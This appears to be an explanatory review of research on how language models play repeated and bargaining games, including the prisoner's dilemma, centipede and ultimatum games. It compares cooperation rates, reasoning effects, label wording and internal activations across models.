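| Both follow the plan | 3, 3 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 9, 9 |
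| First driver goes straight in round 1 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 7, 11 |

The second driver punishes the first by going straight in both remaining rounds. This threat is credible because the two drivers would be playing an equilibrium in each of those rounds. If the second driver breaks the plan, the first punishes the second in the same way. These totals don't include the crash payoff, so the plan is an equilibrium whether the crash is mild or severe.

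Two rounds wouldn't be enough for this kind of plan, because only one driver can get 5 in the last round, and the driver due to get 1 loses nothing by going straight in the first round. Benoît and Krishna proved in 1985 that if every player prefers some of a game's one-round equilibria to others, a long enough match can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each player more than they could secure alone.

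A low rate of going straight in Affonso's ten-round matches is therefore not enough to show that a model departed from equilibrium. Two drivers could both swerve for eight rounds and then take turns going straight in the last two, which would be an equilibrium worth 30 points apiece. Each would go straight in 10% of rounds, barely more than the rate of under 9% that Affonso found for 20 of the 25 models. We would need to know whether a model went straight near the end, or in response to an opponent who did, and the paper gives no round-by-round figures for chicken. The story-based scenarios of Cobben and colleagues had only one round, so constant swerving there still isn't an equilibrium.

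### What models do in the last round

Affonso gives round-by-round figures for the ten cooperation games, which include the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt stated the number of rounds, so the models could know which round was last. The table shows the percentage of matches in which each model cooperated in a given round.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79 | 56 | 57 |
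| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 65 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 76 | 59 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 74 | 61 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 57 | 47 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 66 | 54 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 41 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In earlier experiments, people typically cooperated 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. The Claude models cooperated more often than that, and the other models less. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in at least 54% of matches in each of the first nine rounds, but in none in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in less than 3% of matches in every round.

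These frontier models played only against fixed programs. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles the best response to tit-for-tat. Affonso compares it to the reputation-building in Kreps and colleagues' model, and Gemini's written reasoning fits that account because it often mentions trust and reputation until round nine and then turns to defecting. But a player who correctly guessed that the opponent was reciprocating would make the same moves without trying to seem trustworthy.

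GPT-5 Nano came closest to the unravelling prediction, but that doesn't mean it scored well. A player who always defects earns 14 points against tit-for-tat, less than half the 32 available. GPT-5 Nano also played against other models, some of which would have rewarded cooperation too.

Theory doesn't predict exactly zero for the last round in all of these games. In the one about harvesting a shared resource, the equilibrium is to stop just short of the point where the resource collapses. The gap between Claude and Gemini is much too large for this to explain, since both played the same games.

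### How far to trust the figures

Affonso's paper is a single-author preprint, and the frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once. Across all games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 out of 72 matches. If we treat the matches as independent, its true rate could plausibly be between 45 and 68%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in the last round of 0 out of 61 matches, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. These samples are too small to rank the Claude Opus models against each other, but large enough to distinguish them from Gemini 3 Pro.

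The mismatch in the paper's trial counts is probably an error in its description of the design, since the counts listed for each model add up to the stated total of 51,906. According to another passage, the last-round analysis used between 7 and 20 matches per model. But the table of cooperation rates lists between 56 and 616 matches per model, and these counts add up to the 7,668 reported for that analysis.

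### Retaliation and forgiveness

Affonso measured how often each model cooperated immediately after its opponent cooperated, and how often it did so immediately after its opponent defected. For tit-for-tat, these rates would be 100% and 0%.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
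| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude's reciprocity may explain why it cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. In earlier rounds, it cooperated with nearly every opponent who had just cooperated and almost none who had just defected. If it treated round ten the same way, and about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, it would have cooperated 57% of the time.

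The last round also makes Gemini 3 Pro look less reciprocal than it was. It returned its opponents' cooperation 77.5% of the time, but that figure includes round ten, in which it always defected. If its opponents cooperated about as often in round nine as in the other rounds, the rate before round ten was about 87%.

Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders whose play resembles grim trigger, a program that defects for the rest of the match once the opponent defects. The figures don't establish this, because tit-for-tat also defects after each defection by the opponent. The two programs differ only once the opponent starts cooperating again, when tit-for-tat cooperates too and grim trigger keeps defecting.

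Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 against a program that defects in the first round and cooperates in every round after it. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, regardless of the labels, the order of the options or the unit of payment. Defecting is the best response to a program that will cooperate whatever happens, though it also looks like continued retaliation. When the researchers told GPT-4 the program's rule in advance, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points.

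GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it returned to cooperation in round three. Its unforgiving play therefore depended on what it was told about the opponent. People also forgive more readily when they know that a defection may have been accidental. These results are from 2023, and Affonso's data show that later models from the same company can behave very differently.

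### Changes between generations

Across all the cooperation games and opponents, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. Among the even smaller Nano models, the rate fell from 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

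Affonso reports a 33-fold decline for OpenAI, but that compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. The decline between two Mini models is still eightfold. Neither company's trend holds across all its models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7%, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable than comparisons within the Mini or Flash lines, because the frontier models faced different opponents. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 39% of the time and its larger models about 70%, but some of that gap may be because the Haiku models faced less cooperative opponents.

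### When nobody knows which round is last

Players can't reason backward from the last round if they don't know which round it will be. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. They told the models this chance and instructed them to maximise their total score.

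Suppose your opponent plays grim trigger. Cooperating earns 3 points in every round, while defecting earns 5 once and then 1 per round. Cooperating earns at least as much on average if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. The table shows the expected totals, ignoring a 30-round cap on matches, and how often two models cooperated across all their opponents.

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
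|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini cooperated when a long match was likely and almost never when it wasn't, as the theory recommends. Payne and Alloui-Cros say that GPT-4o mini did the opposite, but its rise to 96% cooperation may come largely from the shorter matches. When each round has a 75% chance of ending the match, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, compared with about a tenth when the chance is 10%. A model that always opened by cooperating and retaliated later would therefore cooperate at a higher rate in short matches without changing its strategy. Even so, GPT-4o mini kept opening with cooperation when matches were likely to be short, where the theory recommends defecting.

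Shorter matches can't explain Gemini's result. Opening moves made up such a large share of all moves that Gemini could only have had a 2% cooperation rate by almost never cooperating in the first round.

The tournaments also simulated evolution. Each began with two copies of each of 12 kinds of player, and kinds with higher scores gained copies over five phases. When the chance of ending was 75%, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 copies to 16, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. When the chance was 25%, the population didn't change.

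Survival in such a tournament depends on which strategies the researchers include. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found that cooperation succeeded in Robert Axelrod's earlier tournament because the available strategies were restricted. Once the available strategies allowed the finite game's equilibria, cooperation eventually died out, although it could last for a long time first. None of Payne and Alloui-Cros's ten programs always defects, which made cooperation safer than it might otherwise have been.

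Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old. They labelled the moves C and D, so the models could easily have recognised the game. The change in Gemini's choices is better evidence than the population counts, because it is based on many separate decisions.

### The centipede game

In a centipede game, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or passing. Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, had people play two versions with six decisions each. The table shows what each player gets if someone takes the larger share.

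| Decision | Who decides | Player A gets | Player B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |

If B passes at the sixth decision, both players get nothing in one version and split the sum equally in the other. B gets more by taking in either version. Expecting this, A takes 150 at the fifth decision instead of passing and getting 60. B therefore takes 120 at the fourth decision. The same reasoning applies at each earlier decision, so A takes 30 at the first instead of passing and getting 20. Both players would have got more if A had waited until the third decision or later to take.

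*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) notes that immediate taking poorly predicts how people play. In the version that ended with nothing, people most often stopped at the second or third decision. In the version that ended with an equal split, many stopped near the start and many others went to the end. The share who stopped at the first decision of that version fell from 30% to 15% when the participants played again.

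Saponara and colleagues also gave the participants questions with tempting wrong answers, which measure a person's tendency to stop and reflect. The scores didn't predict how people played, but those who departed from the equilibrium tended to give more to others in a separate task about dividing money. This suggests that many people pass because of what they want, and gives little support to the idea that they pass because they haven't thought hard enough.

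In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the same two games to eight language models with extended reasoning switched off. They asked for a choice at each decision in turn and recorded the probability each model assigned to taking. At most decisions, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B took almost every time. GPT-5.4 always took from the third decision onward. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with an equal split, and in the other version its probability of taking rose sharply only in the second half of the game.

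The models also took the comprehension test that the researchers had written for people. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B passed it less than 23% of the time, although they played close to the equilibrium. Most of the other models passed more than 97% of the time. Playing the equilibrium is thus poor evidence that a model understands the game, since a model that generally takes whatever is on offer would make the same moves.

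Affonso included centipede games with six and ten decisions but doesn't report how individual models played them.

### Unable to reason backward, or unwilling to act on it

A model that cooperates near the end of a match may have failed to reason backward, or it may have found the payoff-maximising move and chosen another. In the last round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so choosing it requires no backward reasoning. A failure to reason backward therefore doesn't explain Claude's cooperation in round ten. Claude may have overlooked that the round was the last, kept reciprocating out of habit, or cared about something besides its own points.

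Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they still mention fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning in the last round. But he accepts that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. GPT-5.1's play in the centipede game raises the same question. When it passed at the sixth decision, it gave up part of a guaranteed 180 points for an equal split, and no later move by the other player could have made up the loss. The prompt asked for the choice it most preferred and didn't tell it to earn as much as possible.

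GPT-4o mini's cooperation in very short matches is harder to explain by a difference in aims, because Payne and Alloui-Cros had told it to maximise its score. It probably either didn't work out what a 75% chance of the match ending after each round implied, or didn't follow the instruction.

Extended reasoning doesn't seem to make models defect much more. Affonso compared three pairs of models with and without it, and all three scored higher with it in games that test strategic depth, including the centipede games. Cooperation fell only from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated more than its ordinary one, though these are separate models and may differ in other ways. If poor foresight were the main cause of cooperation, extended reasoning should have made models cooperate noticeably less.

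Researchers could measure foresight directly with an opponent whose rule the model knows. Suppose the prompt says that a program will play tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. The best response is then to start defecting in round nine. If the program will defect in both of the last two rounds, the best response is to start in round eight. Researchers could move the program's first certain defection earlier and see whether the model adjusts, which would show how many steps back it can reason. In Affonso's matches against ordinary tit-for-tat, even a player with perfect foresight should wait until round ten to defect.

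Researchers could test willingness by changing the model's stated aim while keeping the game the same. If a model cooperates in the last round by default but defects when told to earn as many points as possible, it was already able to find the better move. Saponara and colleagues did something similar by telling models they had previously made particular choices about sharing points with a stranger. The more generous those choices were, the less likely the models generally were to take in the centipede game. But the researchers didn't ask the models to predict the other player's next move or identify the move that would earn the most. A model that answers both questions correctly and still passes is choosing not to act on its reasoning, while one that answers them wrongly may not have reasoned backward at all.

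## Why some models cooperate more than equilibrium predicts

There are four main explanations for why language models cooperate when the equilibrium is to defect. Training may have given them a preference for fair outcomes, or they may imitate how people play. They may also be reacting to words in the prompt, such as "Cooperate", or failing to work out the equilibrium. Each fits some of the evidence, but none fits every model.

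### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a player cares about fairness and values its payoff half a point less for each point it finishes ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, exploiting a cooperator is then worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 1. This player therefore cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, even in the last round, and defects against anyone it expects to defect. Renaming the moves or multiplying all the payoffs by ten wouldn't change its choices.

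If models imitate people, changes to the game should affect them as they affect people. Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37% in human experiments with a single round. According to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), larger stakes usually change people's behavior modestly, and tend to do so in one direction within a given game. Time to think may matter too. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who decided faster cooperated more, though researchers dispute how to interpret it.

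If models cooperate because of what the moves are called, they should stop when researchers rename the moves. More reasoning should make cooperation rarer if it comes from failing to find the equilibrium, although finding it takes little reasoning in a single round where defecting always gives the higher payoff.

| Explanation | Neutral labels | All payoffs multiplied | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
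| Preference for fairness | No change | No change | Little change |
| Imitation of people | Little change | Small change | Perhaps less cooperation |
| Reaction to words | Large change | No change | Less cooperation if reasoning turns to the payoffs |
| Failure to find the equilibrium | No change | No consistent change | Less cooperation |

Za and colleagues' results suggest that a model playing a copy of itself may also expect the copy to make the same choice. A player who reasons this way should cooperate in this game if the chance of a matching choice is above 5/7, or about 71%.

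### Three models that always cooperate

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt named the game, called the moves Cooperate and Defect, and told each model to maximise its own total payoff. Depending on the condition, the researchers asked for a one-word answer, asked the model to think step by step first, or told it it could reason privately. The table gives the average Nash distance, which is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

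| Model | One-word answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Optional private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 | 0.29 | 1.34 |

When they answered immediately, the three larger models each cooperated in every round of their ten matches. Llama-3-8B's distance of 0.04 is what two copies of it would score if each cooperated once in 50 rounds. Step-by-step reasoning made Llama-3-70B defect almost every time and moved both Qwen models towards defection, though their results varied widely between matches. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so probably only a few of its matches remained cooperative.

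The prompt included the equilibrium, which was for both players to defect, so the larger models' one-word answers are hard to explain as a failure to calculate it. But mutual cooperation may not have been a mistake. The prompt didn't specify when the match would end, so the argument for defecting that depends on a known last round doesn't apply. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version on this point. A Nash distance of 2.00 measures how far the models were from the equilibrium of a single round.

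The larger models' cooperation was conditional. When one of them played Llama-3-8B, both players ended up defecting, with average distances between 0.07 and 0.09, which means the larger model cooperated in only about two or three of the 50 rounds. When two different larger models played each other, they cooperated throughout. Ordinary retaliation would also produce this spread of defection, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call contagious.

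In this experiment, only the smallest model defected. *LLMs play prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post about a tournament of more than 100 models, also reports that smaller models defect more than larger ones in the same series.

### Reading the choice layer by layer

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside the models for the source of the cooperation. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. The researchers applied this conversion after each layer to see what the model would have produced if it had stopped there. They compared only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect", scaled to add up to 1.

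In Llama-3-8B, Defect was more probable than Cooperate through layer 23. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 0.95 at layer 30 and fell to 0.39 at layer 31, the last layer. The two larger models in the table also showed a late rise but lost less of it by the last layer.

| Model | Highest probability of Cooperate | Final probability | Nash distance with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
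| Llama-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Llama-3-70B had the highest final probability of cooperating, but it defected most when reasoning step by step, which was the format of these prompts. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim that the final probabilities put the models in the same order as their play in that format, but they describe Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation when on their own scale it means full defection. The final probabilities do separate Llama-3-8B from the two larger models when all three answer in one word.

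The probabilities are also only loosely connected to what the models would have written. These prompts asked for reasoning before a choice and left out chat formatting. When the researchers let Llama-3-8B continue some of them, its text began "Please respond with your answer". So the 0.39 is Cooperate's share of the probability assigned to two words, neither of which the model was about to write. In actual matches, it cooperated in 2% of rounds.

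Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the analysis on Llama-3-8B before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Its probability of Cooperate peaked near 0.99 and stayed high to the end. This counts against the idea that instruction tuning created the cooperative tendency, at least in this model. They suggest that the tendency comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they didn't test that.

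### Changing the choice from inside

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested whether they could control Llama-3-8B's choice by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations at layer 22 for each of two contrasting sets of prompts, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, which specifies how much to raise or lower each activation. Adding a large enough multiple of this direction at three layers raised the probability of Cooperate to 0.97, and subtracting some of it raised the probability of Defect to more than 0.99. However, the larger additions also turned the model's text into nonsense.

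A narrower intervention worked better. The researchers changed only the last prompt token's activation at layer 22, setting its component along this direction to each of 20 values from −30 to +30. The probability of Cooperate rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925, and the text remained fluent. Random directions had erratic effects, so an arbitrary change to the activation doesn't explain the result.

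The method for finding the direction is less reliable. Repeating it on three new sets of prompts gave nearly the same direction each time, but that direction was almost at right angles to the original. Fixing the amount of the new direction never raised the probability of Cooperate above 0.51. The original direction also doesn't represent cooperation in general, since adding it in the stag hunt pushed the model towards the safe option.

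### Removing the word "Cooperate"

The researchers then changed the prompt one feature at a time. The table shows how often the first player in each pair cooperated when the models answered in one word.

| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral description of the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
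| Neutral description, payoffs doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Neutral description, moves called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

For the larger models, only the new labels, Circle and Square, made a big difference. The models stopped cooperating constantly, though they still cooperated in 36 to 52% of rounds. Inside Llama-3-8B, the late rise in the probability of cooperating also disappeared. These results support the view that the models were reacting to the words. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that the larger models cooperated because they had worked out the value of a long relationship, because the payoffs and the length of the match favoured cooperation just as much under the new labels.

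Llama-3-8B probably defected in the prisoner's dilemma because it recognised the game. Removing the game's name and description raised its cooperation from 2% to 51%, even though the moves were still called Cooperate and Defect. But its final internal probability of Cooperate stayed between 0.36 and 0.39 in all four versions that used those words, while its cooperation rate ranged from 2% to 100%. That probability therefore can't fully explain the model's choices.

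Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and neutral labels. They counted how often the average Nash distance was 0.1 or less.

| Model | Share of 48 games near an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% |

The threshold is strict. In a game with one pure equilibrium, a pair would miss it if one player made the wrong move in four of the 50 rounds, even if both played perfectly afterwards. Still, no model came close to the equilibrium in any of the 12 games where it requires randomising. Removing the cooperative words therefore didn't show that the models could reliably find equilibria. This weakens the paper's conclusion that a word-triggered mechanism, rather than a lack of competence, keeps models from equilibrium play.

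Six of the random games were social dilemmas like the prisoner's dilemma. The three larger models cooperated in 0 to 39% of rounds in these games, but the published rates must cover only one of the two players. In one game, Llama-3-8B has a cooperation rate of 0% and a Nash distance of 0.98, which is possible only if the copy it played against cooperated about 69% of the time.

### Cooperation under neutral labels

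A reaction to the word "Cooperate" can't be the general explanation, because Affonso's prompts used letters for the moves and the four larger Claude models he tested still cooperated about 70% of the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined open models that date from 2024 and are small by the standards of late 2026. Outside researchers can't examine the internals of closed models such as Claude in the same way, so nobody has tested whether those models contain a similar mechanism.

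Claude's cooperation seems to depend on repetition. When Cobben and colleagues gave models 490 single-round prisoner's dilemmas with only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium 91% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 never reached mutual cooperation with a copy of itself in that format, but it cooperated in the first round of every repeated cooperation game that Affonso ran. An unconditional wish to benefit the other player would have produced cooperation in both experiments. Both results could fit a learned habit of returning cooperation, or a dislike of finishing ahead if the model expects strangers to defect in a single round but expects cooperation from a partner who has already cooperated.

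Affonso found that who developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it used extended reasoning. This suggests that training matters, but developers also use different data and model designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training methods. Simple imitation of people doesn't easily explain the results either, because models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, while the human average was 37%.

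Wording can matter even when the labels and incentives stay the same. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) described a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in two ways. One prompt said the game would last one round, and the other said it would continue after each round with probability 0.

| Player | "One round" | "Probability 0 of continuing" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% |
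| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% |

Each model made only about 32 decisions per version, so the small differences mean little, but the gap for Claude 3.5 is too large to be chance. Mentioning a possible future round seems to have been enough to make it cooperate, even though the stated probability of one was zero. People barely responded to the change in wording, but they cooperated more when the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%. The models' average cooperation rate stayed at about 38%.

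The story around a game can also affect how much models cooperate. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that early models generally cooperated more when the same payoffs came with a story about friends sharing something.

### More reasoning

Li and Shirado gave models 100 trials each of a single-round prisoner's dilemma and compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same developers.

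| Without extended reasoning | Cooperation | With extended reasoning | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | o1 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96% |

The large drops in cooperation for OpenAI and Google fit the idea that reasoning makes models consider the payoffs instead of answering from habit. But GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The Claude comparison used the same model with and without extended thinking, and cooperation hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected without reasoning, so a lack of reasoning alone doesn't explain why models cooperate.

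Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o. In a public goods game, four players each decide whether to pay into a pot, which is doubled and divided equally among them. A player who pays in gets back only half of that contribution, so each player always earns more by keeping the money. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and 33% when it worked through 15 steps. The content of the steps may have caused part of the drop, since GPT-4o wrote them itself and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest".

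In groups of four that played ten rounds, replacing GPT-4o with o1 lowered everyone's contributions. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its money. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found less cooperation from reasoning models in public goods games where players could pay to punish others.

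These results come from older models. In Affonso's more recent comparisons, mostly of repeated games, extended reasoning barely changed how much models cooperated. One possible reason is that reasoning leads models to defect in a single round, but in a longer match it can also lead them to cooperate with a partner who reciprocates.

Reasoning doesn't always bring models closer to payoff-maximising play, either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could help each other at no cost to themselves. Some capable models still withheld help, which they treated as bargaining power in their written reasoning. o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times. GPT-4.1 mini rarely withheld help on purpose but still did badly because it handled the task poorly. Similarly low cooperation can therefore result from either strategy or incompetence.

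How much history the prompt includes can also affect cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that in one social dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one earlier round and 25% when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated at least 99.9% of the time however much history it saw. Both models answered without reasoning first.

### Larger stakes

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the best responses or equilibria, so equilibrium players should not react to it. Han and colleagues tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with moves labelled Option A and Option B and payoffs given as penalties to minimise. They multiplied the penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and had each model play against itself. The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales.

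| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok and GPT generally cooperated more as the penalties grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Most of the change happened among the smallest penalties. Neither a stable preference for fairness nor imitation of people predicts this pattern. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process fractions differently from whole numbers, or may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes, but their experiment can't separate these possibilities.

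The prompts also told each model that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. Qwen and Grok also did so when the penalties were scaled up. A model that treated the penalties as rewards would behave this way. If the penalties are read as rewards, the table is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the two options swap roles, so a selfish player would choose the option that the researchers count as cooperation.

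Han and colleagues checked that their own records scored the options correctly, but this doesn't establish that the models understood them. The Chinese and Arabic prompts made the options easier to misread by listing penalties and then telling the model to maximise its reward. Under the cooperative instruction, Claude and Gemini both cooperated more when the penalties were larger, so misreading would explain their results only if it happened mainly with small numbers. Researchers could test for misreading by asking each model, before it plays, which of the four outcomes is best for it.

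## Ultimatums and crisis bargaining

An ultimatum makes the other side choose between accepting an offer and refusing it, which leaves both sides worse off. In the simplest version, game theory predicts that the other side will accept almost anything. People often refuse low offers, and so do some small language models, but few of those models adjust sensibly when refusing becomes the better choice. The same adjustment matters in a crisis, where refusing a demand means a war that the refusing side might win.

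### Why the threat to refuse isn't credible

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say 100 points. If the responder accepts, they divide the points as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. A responder who wants points should therefore accept any positive offer. By backward induction, the proposer offers 1 point, or even 0 if the responder would accept that.

A responder could threaten to refuse anything below 40. If the proposer believes the threat and offers 40, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. It isn't subgame-perfect, because a responder offered 10 would have to give up those 10 points to carry out the threat.

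The threat becomes credible if the responder cares about fairness as well as points. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's formula, in which a player who ends up with less than the other player loses α points of value for each point of the gap. Accepting s points out of 100 is then worth s − α(100 − 2s), which is at least 0 when s is at least 100α/(1 + 2α). A responder with an α of 0.5 refuses anything below 25, and one with an α of 2 refuses anything below 40. An even split is acceptable however large α is.

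The study estimates a model's α from the lowest offer the model usually accepts. The estimates are coarse because the sums being divided ranged from 2 to 10 units. A model that accepts 3 units out of 10 and refuses 2 could have any α between 0.33 and 0.75.

### What people and models offer

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compares model agents with pooled human results. In those results, people playing the ultimatum game offer 40% of the sum on average and refuse 16% of offers. When the other player cannot refuse, people give only 28%, so some of the generosity in the ultimatum game is probably meant to avoid refusal.

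Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. A selfish proposer who expects responders to reject low offers would also offer about 40%, so these results don't show that the Anthropic models are fairer.

Affonso also tested the Nash demand game, in which two players claim shares at the same time and get nothing if the claims add up to more than the total. Anthropic's models claimed 32 to 41%. Two players who each claimed 41% would leave 18% unclaimed, and either could have raised its claim to 59% without pushing the sum over the total. Across all the models, those that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less here.

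Bin Tareaf tested 12 small open models in the ultimatum game. Seven offered an average of between 47 and 51 points out of 100, and the other five had averages ranging from 20 to 60. Only Qwen2.5-14B's average was close enough to the human average to pass the study's equivalence test.

### When models refuse

Some studies, including *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), ask a model for the smallest amount it would accept. Any number it gives is then treated as a threshold, even if its choices wouldn't follow one when given actual offers. Presenting actual offers avoids this problem, but a model playing against a copy of itself sees only the offers the copy makes.

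Bin Tareaf showed every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each. In one version, responders who refused an offer got nothing, as in the usual game. In the other, they got 40 points, so a responder trying to maximise its points should have refused any lower offer. A model that had only memorised how people play would refuse offers below about a third of the sum but accept an offer of 37.

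The table gives the thresholds Bin Tareaf reports for seven of the models. A threshold appears to be the highest offer a model refused, since Qwen3-32B has a threshold of 30 and refused an offer of 30 but accepted 33.

| Model | Refusing pays 0 | Refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |
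| Qwen3-8B | None, accepts everything | None, accepts everything |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | None |

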